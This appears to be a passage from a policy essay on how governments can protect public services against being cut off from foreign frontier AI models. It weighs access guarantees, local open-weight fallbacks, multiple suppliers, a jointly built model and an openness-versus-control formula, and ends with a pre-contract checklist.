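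The G7 countries have got no further. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, says leaders discussed a plan for such access days after the withdrawal, partly to strengthen cyber defences. But when Washington lifted its controls, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, and the EU was still asking for access to Mythos. Helping Washington with supply chains is evidently not enough to get access to the best American models.

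No government appears to have won a published, binding guarantee since June. Britain's testers regained early access in October because the White House changed its mind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*), and it could do so again.

A real guarantee of the kind Woodward and Rogoyski describe would have made a difference in June. Based on agreements that secure energy and weapons supplies, it would require Washington to publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult partners before doing so, make exceptions for allies and offer a remedy if it broke the agreement.

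A guarantee would probably come with political conditions, such as limits on Chinese technology or a promise to buy American. It would also be hard to enforce. Washington would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, the reason it gave in June. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that, under the June executive order on AI, the US government previews certain models before any trusted partner does, and that a classified threshold determines which ones. A partner country therefore can't tell in advance which models a guarantee would need to cover.

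### A fallback the country can run itself

A government can prepare for a cut-off by keeping an open-weight or distilled model on its own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing the weights locally, because a company that hosts an open model can close its service just as a closed developer can. They also advise regularly testing the switch to the backup model. They roughly estimate that national hardware for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure costs tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs single-digit millions.

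A single office needs much less. Suppose a tax office sends 100,000 requests a day to a frontier model and keeps an 8-billion-parameter model as a fallback. All figures here are illustrative.

| Task | Requests a day | Tokens per request | If access to the frontier model stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting letters by subject | 40,000 | 2,000 | The small model takes over |
| Copying names and amounts from forms | 30,000 | 2,000 | The small model takes over, with spot checks |
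| Drafting routine replies from approved texts | 20,000 | 2,000 | The small model takes over, and staff check more drafts |
| Answering questions about unusual rules | 6,000 | 5,000 | Staff answer them |
| Comparing a company's accounts across many documents | 3,000 | 100,000 | Mostly stops |
| Agents updating the office's software | 1,000 | 500,000 | Stops |

The small model can handle simple work, but not tasks that need hard reasoning, rare facts or many steps. As a fallback, it keeps 90% of requests going, but those requests use only 180 million of the 1.01 billion tokens the office consumes each day, or 18%. The long tasks stop, and the office probably had the most reason to buy a frontier model for those.

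The hardware is cheap. Handling 180 million tokens in an eight-hour day means averaging 6,250 a second. If one 80 GB card manages 2,500 a second, the office needs three cards for an average hour and five for an hour twice as busy. Adding a spare makes six, which would cost about $158,000 a year at $3 an hour each, around the clock.

Staff are harder to replace. If each question about an unusual rule takes an official ten minutes, 6,000 of them take 1,000 hours, a day's work for 125 people. An office that has let those people go can't get them back in a week. The budget for a fallback should therefore cover enough officials who still know how to do the work.

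In most months the office can delay comparing company accounts by three weeks, but perhaps not just before a legal deadline. A larger open-weight model could then handle the most urgent cases. A trillion-parameter model fits on eight cards, which cost about $210,000 a year, but a single copy would be far too slow to process all 830 million remaining tokens.

The office should switch to the fallback for a day every few months and compare its answers on a fixed set of past cases. The first test will probably reveal small problems that would stop the fallback from working, such as a login system that depends on the foreign cloud. In cyber defence, Woodward and Rogoyski think an older model can sort security logs, review code and decide which repairs to make first, but they call this "a floor, not parity" with attackers who have a better one.

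### Several suppliers

Leicht argues that middle powers (countries with some influence but no frontier developer) should import frontier AI from several sources and keep a modest capability at home. The right protection depends on which of three risks a country fears.

Competition protects against higher prices, so a ministry should build applications that can use any of several models, and avoid data-centre deals that tie it to one. A supplier might also ration access because it needs the computing power for something else. Leicht proposes buying from data centres in different places, for example in the Gulf, in Norway and at home. To prepare for a complete cut-off, a country needs its own secure machines for its most sensitive work, and access to a developer somewhat behind the frontier, such as Mistral, which European allies could share.

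A second supplier means testing every application twice and perhaps losing a volume discount, but it can make a complete outage much rarer. If each of two suppliers were unavailable on 19 random days a year, both would be down together on only about one day a year. However, a second contract wouldn't help if a government order covered all American developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic would become unavailable on the same day.

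The June order covered only Anthropic, so a second American supplier would have been enough. To protect against a wider order as well, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus an open-weight fallback. Leicht would keep America as the main partner but accepts that some countries will do well by playing the two powers off against each other.

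Leicht is sceptical of governments that try to build a frontier champion, because these projects fail slowly. A minister who has invested a few hundred million dollars has a strong incentive to wait another year and make public offices use an inferior product in the meantime. Leicht would give such companies limited support and no protection from imports. This is sensible advice for ordinary work. But a backup that nobody uses tends to decay, so some offices should use the domestic model every day.

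Leicht wrote before the withdrawal and treated a complete cut-off as a distant, "nuclear" option that would ruin the exporter's reputation. The June withdrawal showed that a cut-off can also happen without anyone meaning to punish allies, which makes the small domestic part of the plan more important than Leicht suggests.

### A frontier model of their own

The most ambitious remedy is for several countries to build a frontier model together. Abecassis and colleagues rate this above importing closed models, adopting open ones or backing national companies, and say each of those three options involves unacceptable trade-offs. That claim is too strong for much government work, since the tax office above can sort its letters with a small open model. Their argument is stronger for defence and for industries that compete on having the best AI.

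By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, the G7 countries other than the United States start from a low base. In October 2025, their combined computing power was equal to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of the American total. The EU planned five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together, the five would have roughly as many chips as SpaceXAI already has at one site, Colossus 2. Woodward and Rogoyski put that site at about 550,000 chips, with a stated plan to reach a million.

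The talent estimate is also generous. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 top researchers from a Google Scholar list for machine learning, which would include a Canadian who has worked in California for twenty years. Some such expatriates might return for good salaries and a project they believed in, but a widely cited researcher may not know how to manage a billion-dollar training run.

The cost is uncertain. Abecassis and colleagues project $1.1 billion for a leading training run in 2026, excluding salaries, and note that Anthropic's chief executive had expected $5 billion to $10 billion by then. Several rich countries could afford even the higher figure, but they would have to pay it again for each new generation of models and agree quickly on who decides what. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that slow consensus has hampered some earlier international projects, and recommend giving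 managers freedom to run this project.

The partnership would also need American chips, so the US government could still limit its growth. And each member would depend on the others, especially on whichever country housed the machines.

Starting smaller could reduce the risk. AMC Insights (2026) suggests a partnership of a few countries that contribute different things, such as low-carbon power and researchers from Sweden. Members would have guaranteed access to the partnership's own models. Countries can also share the computers that run a model before they share the cost of training one. Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan, writing in the Taipei Times, point to Apertus, an open-source Swiss model that public and private computers in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia have served to users around the world. Apertus is well behind the frontier, but the arrangement already works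 without a treaty.

### Which remedy first?

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend layering most of these remedies. The table compares the remedies against three kinds of problems. The cost of the local fallback is Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a whole state.

| Remedy | Cost | Price rise | Developer withdraws a model | Developer's government orders a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Mostly staff time | Good, while the contract lasts | Good | Very little |
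| Agreement between states | Political concessions | None | Little | Some, if the other state keeps its word |
| Local fallback | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Some, as a bargaining tool | Good for routine work | Good for routine work |
| Several suppliers | Extra testing and lost discounts | Good | Good | Good only if they answer to different governments |
| Shared frontier model | Billions of dollars | Good | Good | Good, apart from new chips |

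For most countries the local fallback looks like the best value, because it offers some protection in every column and doesn't rely on anyone else's promise. Woodward and Rogoyski also propose spending tens of millions of dollars a year on training people and testing models. They warn that basic security, such as installing updates and managing passwords, still protects a poor country better than training a model.

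### How much openness is worth the risk?

Singh and Sengupta, who both work for the consultancy Accenture, express the choice between openness and control as a planning problem. Openness, O, runs from 0 for a country with no foreign AI links to 1 for one that is fully connected. Its benefit is g × ln(1 + kO), which grows more slowly as O rises, and its risk is p × O, which grows steadily. A planner should open up until the next bit of benefit equals the next bit of risk. Singh and Sengupta get

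O* = (1 − α) × g / (λ × p) − 1/k

- O* is the best level of openness. If the formula gives less than 0 or more than 1, the planner uses 0 or 1.
- α, between 0 and 1, is how much the country values control compared with openness.
- g and k set how large the benefits are and how soon they level off.
- p is the exposure that openness brings, and λ is how much the country minds it.

Suppose α is 0.5, g is 1, k is 4 and λ is 1. If p is 0.5, the best openness is 0.75. If an event like the June withdrawal persuades the planner that p is 0.8, the best openness halves to 0.375. But the government could bring p back down with a good exit clause and a tested fallback, and then keep using foreign models as before.

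Control, S, has its own index:

S = w_D × D + w_C × C + w_M × M + w_N × N

D, C, M and N are scores from 0 to 1 for a country's control over data, computing power, models and norms. The norms score measures how well AI fits local languages and values. The weights w add up to 1. For most of the scores, spending x gives a score of 1 − e^(−ax), where a measures how well the country turns money into capability. If ax is 1, the score is 0.63, and doubling the spending adds only 0.23. The model score also rises when data and computing power improve together, so buying chips without useful data wastes money.

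The index can help a ministry compare two budgets by showing where the next dollar would raise control most, but it can't measure how sovereign a country is. Singh and Sengupta apply the reasoning to India and the Gulf but don't calculate a score for either. They suggest setting the weights by asking officials and experts to compare priorities, so different panels would produce different rankings.

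Adding the scores together also hides weak points. With equal weights, a country could score nearly 0.75 with no computing power of its own, even though a foreign supplier could stop every system it runs. The formula for O* doesn't include domestic spending, so a country with a perfect fallback gets the same advice as one with none unless the planner lowers p by hand. A minister would learn more from a list of services and how long each could run without its supplier.

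### What to settle before signing

A government should be able to answer these questions before it signs:

- Which services will use the model, how long can each one stop, and which official has accepted that risk?
- Which model will take over, where are its weights, and when is the first full test?
- Will the developer keep a named version running, for how long, and at what price?
- What will the service cost after the credits end, if staff use ten times as many tokens?
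- Who owns the prompts, test cases and fine-tuned weights, and can another supplier use them?
- Where does the data go, who can read it, and when does the developer delete it?
- If the developer's government restricts the model, how soon will the developer say so, what will it refund, and will it apply for a licence?
- Has the developer's government put anything in writing about continued access, and what exceptions has it kept?
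- Who will pay for moving to another supplier, and which officials will still know how to do the work by hand?
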